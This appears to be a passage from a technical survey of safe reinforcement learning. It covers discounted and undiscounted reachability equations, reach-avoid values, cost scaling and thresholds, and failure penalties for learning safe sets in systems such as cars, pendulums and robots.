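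An update is a *contraction* if it brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. The update above is not a contraction, because two different constant estimates below the lowest margin stay equally far apart.

The surplus solutions never overestimate the true value. If $U$ solves the equation, $U$ is never higher than the margin, and from every state some action leads to a state where $U$ is no lower. An agent that starts at $s$ and keeps choosing such actions keeps its margin at $U(s)$ or more forever, so the true value is at least $U(s)$. An exact solution can therefore produce false-unsafe errors but no false-safe ones.

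### Discounting makes the solution unique

Fisac and colleagues proposed the standard remedy in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They mix the present margin into the equation:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

As with the failure critic, we can treat the episode as ending at each step with probability 1 − γ. If it ends, only the current margin counts.

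This update converges because it brings any two estimates closer together. If they differ by at most $D$ at every state, their best next values also differ by at most $D$, and taking the minimum with the same $g(s)$ cannot widen the gap. Multiplying by γ then shrinks it to at most γ$D$. For the parked car, the only solution is now 10. An estimate of −5 starts 15 too low, and with γ = 0.99 each update removes 1% of the remaining gap, so the estimate turns positive after 41 updates.

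An agent without a model learns the same quantity for state-action pairs. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, give the training target as

$$(1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big\},$$

which needs only the margin and the next state that the agent observed. Fisac's method produced the 18-variable result in the survey by Ganai and colleagues.

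### Why the discounted set is too large

The discounted value is never lower than the true one. Substituting the true value $V$ into the right-hand side of the discounted equation gives $(1-\gamma)g(s) + \gamma V(s)$, because the minimum there equals $V(s)$. This is at least $V(s)$, since the worst margin to come cannot exceed the present margin $g(s)$. A higher estimate at the next state never lowers the update, so repeating the update never lowers the estimate. The repeated updates converge to the discounted solution, so that solution is at least $V(s)$ at every state.

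The discounted set therefore contains the largest safe set, but it may also contain doomed states. Even a perfectly trained critic can classify doomed states as safe, though it never classifies a state in the largest safe set as unsafe. Lowering γ gives the present margin more weight, which can enlarge the set but never shrink it.

The size of the error is easiest to see with a margin of +1 before failure and −1 from then on. A failed state has the value −1. Each step further back multiplies the distance from +1 by γ, so a state from which the agent fails after $T$ steps, even under the best policy, has the value

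$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^T.$$

This value is nonnegative once $\gamma^T \le 0.5$. At γ = 0.99, a state 69 steps from unavoidable failure therefore counts as safe. A failure critic with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same boundary, so a two-valued margin has the same hidden time limit.

A distance margin also has a bias, but of a different size. The table gives the boundary that this margin produces for a car at 20 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, if the margin keeps falling when the car overshoots the wall. The last column gives the number of updates that guarantees the initial error falls by 99%.

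| γ | ±1 margin: ignores a certain failure from | Distance margin: car counts as safe from (truth: 40 m) | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 13.8 m | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 35.0 m | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 39.5 m | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 39.9 m | 46,050 |

With γ = 0.99, the car at 30 m scores −5 instead of −10 and is still classified as doomed, but the car at 36 m scores +1 and is wrongly classified as safe. The ±1 margin would classify both correctly, because a doomed car at this speed crashes within 40 steps. The bias therefore also depends on how the margin is scaled.

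Raising γ reduces the bias but slows learning. Hsu and colleagues report that when they started with γ as high as 0.99, convergence became extremely slow and the network could not learn the value well. In some of their tasks, they instead started at 0.8 and halved the difference between γ and 1 after each 5% of training. With this schedule, the set given by the avoid-only value starts far too large and shrinks towards the correct one, so its error is largest early in training, which is a problem for an agent that already relies on it then.

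Another remedy keeps γ fixed and counts a state as safe only if it scores at least some positive threshold η. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, object that no simple rule connects η with γ, and the car example supports their objection. With γ = 0.99, the distance margin puts the boundary 0.7 m too close to the wall at 10 m/s, 5 m too close at 20 m/s and 36 m too close at 40 m/s. A threshold of 36 m would make the estimate safe at all three speeds, but a car at 10 m/s, which can stop in 10 m, would have to stay about 45 m from the wall.

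### Asking whether the agent can reach safety

Discounting errs in the other direction if the agent has to reach a target as well as avoid failure. Let $\ell(s)$ be a second margin that is positive inside the target set and negative outside it. The *reach-avoid value* satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \max\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\} \Big\}.$$

The value is positive if the agent can reach the target without failing on the way. Hsu and colleagues discount it by giving weight 1 − γ to $\min\{\ell(s), g(s)\}$, the outcome if the episode ended now. If it did end now, an agent that had not yet reached the target would count as unsuccessful, so discounting lowers the value. They prove that the discounted set always lies inside the true set, grows as γ rises, and under mild conditions approaches the true set as γ goes to 1.

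With margins of ±1, a state from which the agent needs at least $N$ safe steps to reach the target has the value $2\gamma^N - 1$. At γ = 0.99 this turns negative at 69 steps, as before, but now the error is to reject a good state. For example, if the target is to stand still in front of the wall, the estimate classifies a car at 40 m/s as unsafe even when the wall is kilometres away, because the car needs 80 steps to stop.

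One drawback is that someone has to supply a target. The value also doesn't account for what happens after the agent gets there. If the target were "any speed below 5 m/s", the agent could reach it and roll into the wall a moment later. A reach-avoid set is a safe set only if the agent can stay safe after reaching the target, for example by remaining there. Even then, the set omits safe states from which the agent never reaches the target, such as those of an aircraft that can circle indefinitely but has nowhere to land.

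The guarantee also applies only to the exact solution. Hsu and colleagues trained networks on several simulated systems and compared the predictions with what happened when the learned policy ran. The *false-success rate*, which is how often the network predicted success and the policy failed, was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a car with three state variables that moves at constant speed and steers. It was 20% for a lunar lander with six variables and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. False failures were rarer in all four cases, between 2.5% and 6.7%. In theory, the exact solution errs only on the cautious side, so the networks' own errors outweighed the effect of discounting.

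For the two cars, Hsu and colleagues removed the false successes by simulating the learned policy from each state being checked and replacing the network's prediction with the outcome. This works as long as the simulator is accurate, but it gives the set for the learned policy, which can be smaller than the largest possible set.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, drop the margins altogether. Their *safe-arrival value* only needs to know whether a state lies in the failure set, in a known safe *base set*, or in neither. It is 1 in the base set, 0 in the failure set, and elsewhere a discount factor β times the value of the next state. If the policy reaches the base set safely after $N$ steps, the value is therefore

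$$V = \beta^N,$$

and if it never does, the value is 0. Changing β changes the scores but not the set of states that score above 0. The failure critic in the previous section has a similar property, since its exact score is 0 only where failure never comes. The difference lies in what happens when a network's errors force the user to pick a threshold slightly above 0. For the failure critic, such a threshold admits states whose failure is far off. For the safe-arrival value, it rejects states whose rescue is far off. With β = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.05, the estimate drops states that need more than 298 steps to reach the base set.

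Yun and colleagues argue that this value is also easier to learn than a reach-avoid value, which depends on the scale and shape of the two margins and often requires a gradual increase in γ. Their method as a whole is not model-free. They need the equations of motion to construct the base set around an equilibrium, where a linear controller provably keeps the system safe. They then use the critic to train a backup policy, and find the safe set by simulating that policy through the known dynamics to see which states it can rescue, rather than by reading the set directly from the critic.

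On a lane-keeping task with three state variables, the measured recoverable region was 0.33 with the learned backup policy, up from 0.23 with a hand-designed one. In a separate test that gave the policy more time, the recoverable states covered 98.18% of the grid-computed largest safe set on one cross-section. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, the share of relevant states from which the backup policy could recover rose from 60% to 84%. These figures show that training with the value produces good backup policies, but they do not measure how accurately one could classify states by thresholding the critic, as an agent without a model would have to do.

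### Learning a yes-or-no answer without discounting

Castellano and colleagues keep the undiscounted equation and deal with its surplus solutions directly. They reduce the margin to a failure flag $i(s)$, which is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, and learn a label $b(s,a)$ that is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe:

$$b(s,a) = i(s) + \big(1-i(s)\big)\min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

A state-action pair is unsafe if the agent has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. The *binary Bellman operator* applies this rule to the labels of all pairs. Because the labels take only two values, Castellano and colleagues can describe every labeling that the operator leaves unchanged. One is spurious and labels every pair unsafe. In any other, the states with at least one safe action form a control-invariant set without failures, and no state outside that set can reach it.

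This second property stops the set from being arbitrarily small, but does not guarantee that it is the largest safe set. For example, if the car cannot reverse, the states from which it can stop before a phantom wall 50 m in front of the real one form a consistent solution. A car outside this set can never enter it, so labeling a car parked 10 m from the real wall "unsafe" causes no contradiction. If the car could reverse, it could back up from there into the set, and the set would no longer be a solution.

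The algorithm therefore needs some state-action pairs that are known to be safe, such as pairs near an equilibrium or from the trajectories of a trusted policy. It trains a network to label these pairs safe and then repeats the following steps:

1. The agent runs several episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network labels safe.
2. The algorithm computes a new label for every stored transition from the equation above, and keeps the transitions that come out unsafe.
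3. It trains the network until it classifies both the known-safe pairs and the unsafe transitions correctly.
4. It recomputes the labels with the changed network and trains again if any prediction disagrees.

The known-safe pairs keep the network from settling on the all-unsafe solution. They also rule out the phantom wall if they include the car parked at 10 m. Only the unsafe labels spread backward through the data, one step at a time. The boundary between the known-safe pairs and the pairs labelled unsafe depends on how the network generalises, and the agent tests it by driving in that region.

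Castellano and colleagues tried the method on a simulated pendulum that starts upright and must not fall past the horizontal. Its state is its angle and angular speed, and the agent chooses among five torques. The known-safe data were a small grid of pairs near the upright position. Episodes started from safe states and lasted at most 200 steps. They compared the method with Fisac's discounted value, using γ = 0.9999 and several thresholds η.

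Over five runs, the binary method failed less often during training, and afterwards its policy was safe in almost every episode. The discounted critic matched this only with high thresholds, which made it more conservative by leaving it fewer actions to choose from. However, the experiment does not separate the effects of discount bias from those of network error, and the bias should be small because γ is so close to 1.

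The theory is also limited to deterministic systems with a finite number of actions. Its guarantee holds if the equation is satisfied at every state, but the algorithm can check only the transitions it has stored. A network that fits all of them can still label a state between two samples as safe when failure from it is unavoidable. However, the user no longer has to tune γ and η together, because the cut-off between the two labels stays at one half.

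### Looking further ahead in each update

In all the updates so far, information about a failure moves back one step at a time, and each step relies on an estimate that may itself be wrong. One alternative is to wait until the end of an episode and take the smallest margin that occurred. This avoids relying on estimates but requires complete episodes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, combine the two. They work with a danger signal that is positive in failure; with the sign reversed to match the safety margin, their training target is

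$$y_t = \min\big\{\, g_t,\ g_{t+1},\ \dots,\ g_{t+n-1},\ b \,\big\}.$$

The number of steps $n$ is random and averages 1/(1 − λ), which is 1 for λ = 0, 2 for λ = 0.5, 20 for λ = 0.95 and 100 for λ = 0.99. With probability $\delta^n$, the last entry $b$ is the critic's estimate for the state reached after $n$ steps. Otherwise, $b$ is the highest possible margin, which does not affect the minimum.

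The update is a contraction when δ is below 1, because it sometimes doesn't use the old estimate. With λ and δ both at 0.99, an update shrinks the largest error by at least half, compared with 1% for the one-step discounted update at γ = 0.99. The parameter λ controls accuracy, and the solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1. Chen and colleagues present having separate parameters for contraction and accuracy as the main advantage over using γ for both.

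The bias remains, however. Their proof shows that for λ below 1 the solution never overstates the danger, so any error is again on the unsafe side. Solving the equation exactly for a margin of ±1 with λ = δ = 0.99 shows that a doomed state counts as safe if failure is at least 167 steps away, compared with 69 steps for the discounted equation. Lowering δ to 0.9 reduces the 167 steps to 79, so in practice δ also affects accuracy.

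The multi-step target also changes which set the critic learns. The margins $g_{t+1}$, $g_{t+2}$ and so on come from the actions the agent took, so the critic learns the value of that policy, and the region where this value is positive is the policy's safe set. Unlike the one-step update, the multi-step target cannot take the maximum over actions at each step.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They first trained a walking policy, then disturbed the robot at the start of each episode and trained critics on the recorded trajectories. The three tasks were walking on flat ground, walking on slopes and stairs, and walking while avoiding a ball. They then applied critics trained in simulation to recordings of people pushing a real G1 or throwing balls at it. The table gives the false-safe rate, which is the share of states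 leading to failure that the critic classified as safe.

| Critic | Flat, simulated | Rough, simulated | Ball, simulated | Flat, real | Ball, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step discounted | 49.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% | 72.2% |
| λ = 0.5 | 31.9% | 45.5% | 48.0% | 18.8% | 48.4% |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.4% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 31.8% |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| Trained on full outcomes | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 19.9% | 23.2% |

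The last row is a benchmark trained directly on the worst margin in each complete episode. In simulation, the critic with λ = 0.99 comes close to this benchmark. The critic's mean squared error on flat ground was 0.09, against 1.04 for the one-step method, so it was not classifying every state as unsafe. Lowering δ raised the false-safe rate on flat ground from 0.2% to 7.8% at δ = 0.9 and 17.5% at δ = 0.5.

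Slow learning, rather than bias, may explain part of the one-step method's poor performance. Training lasted only 2,000 steps, during which γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99. Setting λ to 0 gives a one-step target without the discounted average, and this target produced nearly the same false-safe rates in simulation as the discounted method. This suggests that the single-step lookahead is the main problem in these tasks.

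Safety was much harder to estimate on the real robot, where even the benchmark missed a fifth of the doomed states in both tasks. On flat ground, the short lookahead of λ = 0.5 did best. Chen and colleagues suggest that long lookahead depends on predictable trajectories, which noisy sensor readings from the robot's body do not provide. λ = 0.99 kept its advantage in the ball task, where a motion-capture system tracked the ball's smooth path. They recommend choosing λ so that the average lookahead matches the usual time to failure, but this means the user again has to set a time horizon.

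### Discounting the margin instead of the equation

The last repair keeps discounting but applies it somewhere else. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by a discount before taking the minimum. They develop the theory in continuous time for reaching a target and note that the avoid problem works the same way. In discrete steps, the avoid version is

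$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t\ge 0}\ \gamma^t g(s_t), \qquad V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

The second equation is a contraction, since γ multiplies the only term that contains the estimate. Its unique solution separates safe states from doomed ones for any γ between 0 and 1, because multiplying a margin by γ can shrink it but never changes its sign. Fisac's equation averages present and future margins, so a large positive margin now can cancel a negative one later. With γ = 0.9, the car at 30 m and 20 m/s scores +16.2 under Fisac's equation and −0.34 under the second.

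Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, apply the same idea to reach-avoid problems with worst-case disturbances. They discount both margins over time and prove that the resulting set is exactly the reach-avoid set for every positive discount rate, which removes the conservatism of the earlier discounted version. However, they compute the value from known equations and demonstrate the method on a car with three state variables.

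In the avoid problem, the value has the exact sign but no longer measures how much room the agent has. If the agent can stay safe for ever, the discounted margins $\gamma^t g(s_t)$ shrink towards 0, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0. The critic then has to separate 0 from numbers that may be very slightly negative. For the car above, the network has to distinguish −0.34 from 0, although the margins run to tens of metres. The boundary is right in theory for any γ, but a network can learn it only if γ is high enough for the time to failure, as with the failure critic and a threshold of zero.

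El-Hajj and colleagues tested the avoid problem on a simulated car moving at 1 m/s that had to steer around a circular region. Their learned boundary closely matched a reference boundary computed without discounting. The paper lists a discount factor of 0.951 per 0.1 s step, although its stated discount rate of 1 per second would give 0.905. At either value, Fisac's equation with a ±1 margin would miss a certain failure 1.4 seconds away. The match is therefore good evidence that the new operator removes the bias in a small problem.

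It is weaker evidence about learning without a model. The training procedure picked states from anywhere in the region and simulated every candidate action using the known dynamics, and El-Hajj and colleagues describe it as approximate dynamic programming. In principle, an agent could replace these simulations with its own transitions, because the equation needs only $g(s)$ and the next state. They leave open whether the updates still converge when a neural network approximates the exact value. The contraction proof does not guarantee this, because fitting the network after each update can increase the error that the update has just reduced.

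## Scaling costs so that the threshold has a meaning

The meaning of a threshold such as 0.1 depends on how costs are scaled. If an engineer raises the cost of a crash from 1 to 25, every value the critic learns becomes 25 times as large, and the same threshold picks out a different set of states. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore defines a safety constraint as the combination of a cost function, a discount factor and a threshold.

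### Costs that last and costs that come once

The obvious remedy is to scale all critic values to between 0 and 1, which requires knowing how large they can get. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) gives the bounds for costs of at most $c_{\max}$ per step. The discounted total is at most $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ over an unlimited run and at most $c_{\max}(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{H-1})$ over $H$ steps. With $c_{\max} = 1$, the first bound is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

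Multiplying the critic's value by $(1-\gamma)/c_{\max}$ scales it to between 0 and 1. The result is a weighted average of future costs, because the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same factor of $1-\gamma$ to define the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state. If the cost is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, the normalised value is the discounted share of time the agent spends in the failure set.

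Suppose a failure begins after $T$ steps and lasts forever. The costs add up to $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ leaves $\gamma^T$. This is the score of the discounted failure critic, so each threshold has the same time horizon as before.

The scaling goes wrong if the crash costs 1 for a single step, as it does when a simulator ends the episode on impact. The raw value is then already $\gamma^T$, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes it far too small. For the doomed car, 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s and 20 steps from the crash, γ = 0.99 gives:

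| Cost signal | Raw value | Multiplied by 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at every step from the crash onwards | 81.8 | 0.818 |
| 1 at the crash only | 0.818 | 0.008 |

In the bottom right case, a threshold of 0.1 classifies every state as safe, including the car's, because even the moment of impact scores only 0.01. If a lasting cost is not scaled, the threshold of 0.1 applies to a scale that runs to 100, and the critic rejects states up to 687 steps from a certain crash instead of 229. This is more cautious, but an error of one thousandth of the scale is then enough to reject a safe state.

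Treating failure as permanent fixes the problem with a one-off cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) defines its problem so that an unsafe state leads back to itself whatever the agent does, and the agent receives the same penalty at every step. The steps after a failure do not have to be simulated, because the training target uses a fixed value for the failed state, which is 1/(1 − γ) on the raw scale and 1 on the normalised scale.

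Violations that last several steps and then stop fall in between. A violation that starts after $T$ steps and lasts $k$ steps has the normalised value $\gamma^T(1-\gamma^k)$. At γ = 0.99, a violation that starts immediately has a value of 0.096 if it lasts ten steps and 0.105 if it lasts eleven, so a threshold of 0.1 allows the first but not the second. Distinguishing violations by their length makes sense for a cost such as time spent in a restricted area, but not for a safe set, because a state that leads to failure is unsafe however briefly the failure lasts.

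Dividing by $c_{\max}$ causes a similar problem when costs grow with severity. If the worst possible crash costs 100 and the doomed car's crash costs 10, the car scores 0.082 even with permanent failure, so a threshold of 0.1 classifies it as safe. To estimate a safe set, it is better to give every failure the same cost and record severity separately.

### Stretching the negative side of a margin

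Multiplying a whole safety margin by a constant changes nothing, because the boundary stays at zero. Changing only the negative side does move the boundary once discounting is involved. Suppose the margin is +1 before failure and −c afterwards. Under the discounted margin equation, a state $T$ steps from unavoidable failure then has the value

$$V = 1-(1+c)\,\gamma^T.$$

The state counts as safe once $\gamma^T \le 1/(1+c)$. At γ = 0.99, raising c from 1 to 9 increases the smallest such $T$ from 69 steps to 230. In the exact solution, a larger c never excludes a state that belongs to the largest safe set, because such a state has the value +1 for any c.

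*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses c = 25 in a method that learns from recorded data. Its signal has the opposite sign, with −1 in a safe state and 25 in a violation. At γ = 0.99, this would move the boundary to 325 steps.

Scaling also works for a distance margin. For the car at 20 m/s with γ = 0.99, the discounted boundary lies at 35.0 m instead of the correct 40 m. Counting each metre beyond the wall as ten metres moves the boundary to about 39.3 m.

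Scaling the costs also reduces the tolerance for network error. Values now run from −c to +1, and a safe state's value is only 1/(1 + c) of that range above the boundary. With c = 9, an error of a tenth of the range turns a safe state into an unsafe one, and with c = 25 an error of 4% is enough. Scaling the costs is therefore equivalent to lowering the threshold of a failure critic to 1/(1 + c), and leads to the same false-unsafe errors.

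### Scaling by the horizon or by the state

Another option is to derive the threshold from the horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, do this for a method that learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures before each action. Each simulated future, or *trace*, has $n$ steps, and each violation costs $C$. A trace counts as safe if

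$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\gamma^{t-1}c_t < \gamma^{n-1}C.$$

The right-hand side is the cost of a single violation at the last step, which is the lowest cost a trace can have if it violates the constraint within $n$ steps. A trace with a lower cost therefore has no violations. The rule works for any cost scale, because doubling $C$ doubles both sides. For the doomed car with $C = 1$, γ = 0.99 and $n = 20$, the crash at the last step gives a cost of 0.826. The trace fails because this cost equals the limit and is not below it.

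The method then checks what proportion of traces are safe, and hands control to a backup policy if the proportion is too low. This keeps the probability of failure separate from its timing, which a single discounted score cannot do. However, the method needs a learned model, so it is not strictly model-free. Goodall and Belardinelli also allow a safety critic to estimate the costs beyond the simulated steps. The critic then has to be very accurate, because with $n = 500$ the limit is only 0.0066.

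Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, normalise separately in each state. They study robots for which properties such as friction or gravity change between episodes, and the agent cannot observe these properties directly. Their score for an action $a$ is

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = -\,\frac{\int_{x \text{ near } a}\pi(x\mid s)\,Q_C(s,x)\,dx}{V_C(s)+\epsilon},$$

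where $Q_C$ and $V_C$ are the expected discounted costs of an action and of the state, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score lies between −1 and 0. It measures how much of the state's expected cost comes from actions close to $a$. Multiplying all costs by 25 leaves it almost unchanged.

But this score cannot define a safe set, because dividing by the state's own cost removes the difference between dangerous and harmless states. A group of actions that the policy chooses 10% of the time scores −0.1 if every action in the state leads to the same crash, and also about −0.1 if every action carries the same tiny risk. Kwon and colleagues use the score only in training, where they add it to the reward value with an adjustable weight. They show that it doesn't change the ranking of policies that never violate the constraint, since these all score 0. During operation,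 they block actions using a learned dynamics model that predicts the next state.

Their safety target is an *average cost rate*, the long-run average of undiscounted costs per step. This rate also depends on whether failure lasts. A permanent failure that costs 1 per step has a rate of 1 however late it begins, so the target has no hidden time horizon. However, a crash that costs 1 only once has a rate of 0.

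### Turning an episode budget into a threshold for states

Many benchmark tasks limit the total undiscounted cost of an episode, whereas critics usually estimate discounted costs from a given state. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, convert one into the other. If a fraction $r$ of the $N$ steps in an episode may be dangerous, at a cost of 1 each, the discounted threshold is

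$$d = r\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma} \approx \frac{r}{1-\gamma}.$$

They allow 10% of steps to be dangerous in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so with γ = 0.99 they require the discounted cost from each state to be at most 0.1 / (1 − γ) = 10. By the same formula, a cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps becomes 2.5. Multiplying by 1 − γ converts these thresholds back to the permitted rates, 0.1 and 0.025, which are the thresholds on the normalised scale.

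The conversion assumes that costs are spread evenly over time. Consider an episode that uses its full budget of 100 dangerous steps out of 1,000. If those steps all come at the start, their discounted cost is 63, more than six times the threshold, but if they all come at the end, it is 0.0075 and the starting state passes easily.

The converted threshold also gives every state the full cost budget, regardless of how much cost the agent has already incurred. Brahmanage and Kumar avoid this by tracking the remaining budget as part of the state.

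A threshold of 10 is also unsuitable for crashes. If a crash incurs a cost of 1 only once, the total never exceeds 10, so every doomed state passes. If failure is permanent and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, a state still passes when certain failure is at least 230 steps away. Ma and colleagues call a state infeasible if no policy can bring its cost down to the limit, so with a limit of 10, a doomed state can count as feasible.

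Ma and colleagues have a second way to mark infeasible states. A network assigns each state a weight for its cost constraint, and training keeps raising this weight where no policy can satisfy the constraint. In practice, they treat any weight above 2 as infinite. They derive this cut-off from the ratio between the gradients of the reward value and the cost value, so multiplying all costs by ten would require lowering it to 0.2.

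### Putting the failure penalty into the reward

The methods so far use separate critics for danger and reward. A simpler and very common approach subtracts a penalty $p$ from the reward when the agent fails and trains one ordinary value function. The size of $p$ then determines whether failure is worth avoiding.

Suppose the car receives a reward of −1 per step to make it hurry, and a crash ends the episode with a penalty of $p$. With γ = 0.99, a car that parks forever has a value of −100. A car that crashes after $T$ steps has a value of $-100 + (100-p)\gamma^T$. If $p$ is below 100, crashing is better than parking, and the best policy for a car that cannot reach its goal is to crash as soon as possible.

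Massiani and colleagues prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a finite penalty is enough to enforce safety if the system is deterministic and every doomed state, from which failure is unavoidable, leads to failure within a fixed number of steps $T_f$. Above a critical penalty $p^*$, every policy that maximises the penalised reward avoids failure wherever possible and achieves the highest reward of any safe policy. They call the resulting value function a *safe value function*. A safe policy never incurs the penalty in the largest safe set, so its value there does not depend on $p$, whereas every policy that starts in a doomed state incurs a discounted penalty of at least $\gamma^{T_f}p$. A large enough $p$ therefore gives every doomed state a lower value than any safe state, and raising $p$ further does no harm in theory.

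For rewards between 0 and 1, and a lowest value of 0 among safe states, their formula becomes

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right].$$

The bracket bounds what the agent could gain by heading for failure, and dividing by $\gamma^{T_f}$ offsets the discounting of a delayed penalty. A car that can no longer avoid the wall hits it within 40 steps if it is travelling at 20 m/s or less. With $T_f = 40$, the formula gives a penalty of 52 at γ = 0.99 and 743 at γ = 0.9. The lower γ needs a much larger penalty because it discounts a failure 40 steps away far more heavily.

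*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* derives a similar bound for a penalty that the agent receives at every step after failure. For the same car and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 0.495 per step, or 49.5 in total, which is close to the bound of 52 for a one-off penalty. Both bounds depend on how long a doomed state can last, which an agent without a model does not know in advance. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent estimates a suitable penalty as it learns and uses the current estimate as its reward whenever it reaches an unsafe state.

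### How narrow the usable threshold can be

Once the penalty is large enough, a threshold on the value function can recover the largest safe set. It has to lie between the highest value of a doomed state and the lowest value of a safe one. Massiani and colleagues computed these limits for a simplified satellite with two state variables, its height and its vertical speed. The satellite fails if it falls too low or drifts out of radio range. They used the known equations, a grid of 401 by 301 states and γ = 0.6, so the results contain no learning error:

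| Reward | Penalty | Usable thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from the penalty | any above 0 | −0.0054 to 0 in the plotted example |
| +1 near the target height, at any speed | 111 | −0.004 to 0 |
| −1 at high speed, and a cost for using the thruster | 136 | −4.54 to −4.53 |

In the lower two rows, the usable interval is about a ten-thousandth of the penalty or less. A neural network that has to represent values down to −111 or −136 is unlikely to be that accurate. The interval is narrow mainly because γ is small. At γ = 0.6, a failure ten steps away contributes only 0.6% of its penalty, so the doomed states that last longest look almost safe. Raising the penalty widens the interval, but the network then has to cover a larger range of values. Raising γ helps more with delayed failures, although it can increase the required penalty if safe states have negative rewards.

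Nobody would guess the bottom row's threshold of −4.53 without already knowing the answer. The natural choice of 0 gives a set that is too small, and the satellite may be unable to stay inside it. Massiani and colleagues trace such difficulties to positive rewards that raise the value of doomed states and negative rewards that lower the value of safe ones. For example, the satellite may be rewarded for being at the right height while moving too fast to be saved. When the penalty is the only reward, a threshold of 0 is always correct in the exact solution, and the value function is the discounted failure critic with its sign reversed. This is a good reason to train a separate safety critic even when the policy learns from a penalised reward.

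*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) extends safe value functions to model-free learning and uses a learned critic with a threshold to constrain actions in later tasks. But the original theory does not automatically carry over to neural networks. In the exact solution, the values of doomed states can fall without affecting those of safe states. A network that fits a smooth function through both will blur the drop at the boundary, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety then.

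Penalties also cannot enforce a risk budget above zero, which requires an explicit constraint. In one example, an agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns 1 and leads to failure. The best policy within the permitted risk takes the risky action 10% of the time. A penalty below 10 makes the agent always take it, and a penalty above 10 makes it never take it. At exactly 10 the two actions are worth the same, so every mixture is equally good, including one that always fails.

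### When the policy keeps some randomness

Many model-free algorithms, including soft actor-critic, reward the policy for being unpredictable. They add a bonus equal to its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, times a *temperature* α. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the action's value. This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty can rule out a dangerous action.

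Suppose an agent has one safe and one dangerous action, and the safe one is worth 5 more. At α = 1 it takes the dangerous action with probability 0.7%, and at α = 5 with probability 27%. Even at α = 1, an agent that faces this choice 100 times has a 49% chance of taking the dangerous action at least once.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker guarantee for this setting in *Viability of Future Actions*. For any δ above 0, a large enough penalty ensures that each action leaving the largest safe set has probability at most δ. If δ is small enough, always taking the most probable action after training makes the agent fully safe. The proof covers deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions. The required penalty rises with the temperature. If the agent is penalized only when it fails, the required penalty also grows exponentially with the length of the longest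 path through states from which failure is unavoidable.

Entropy also pushes the policy away from the edge of the safe set, where fewer actions are safe. In a grid world with a cliff, a safe agent next to the cliff has three actions instead of four, which lowers its maximum entropy from 1.39 to 1.10, so it tends to keep its distance. In a pendulum task, the reward drew the agent towards an angle of 40°, from which its motor was too weak to prevent a fall. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances to their actions. On a one-legged hopping robot, higher temperatures also made the policy more robust, but the robot hopped more slowly and sometimes stood still.

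An entropy bonus also shifts the threshold for a safe set estimate, because two equally safe states can have different values if one offers more choices. The bonus is useful in the critic that trains the policy, but it should not be included in the critic that defines the safe set.

### What "normalised cost" means in offline benchmarks

Papers on *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of records, often report a "normalised cost", which is the average undiscounted cost of an episode divided by the permitted limit. A policy counts as safe if the result is at most 1. This normalisation is unrelated to the scaling of a critic. The result depends on the limit, so a policy with an average cost of 9 scores 0.9 under a limit of 10 and 0.36 under a limit of 25.

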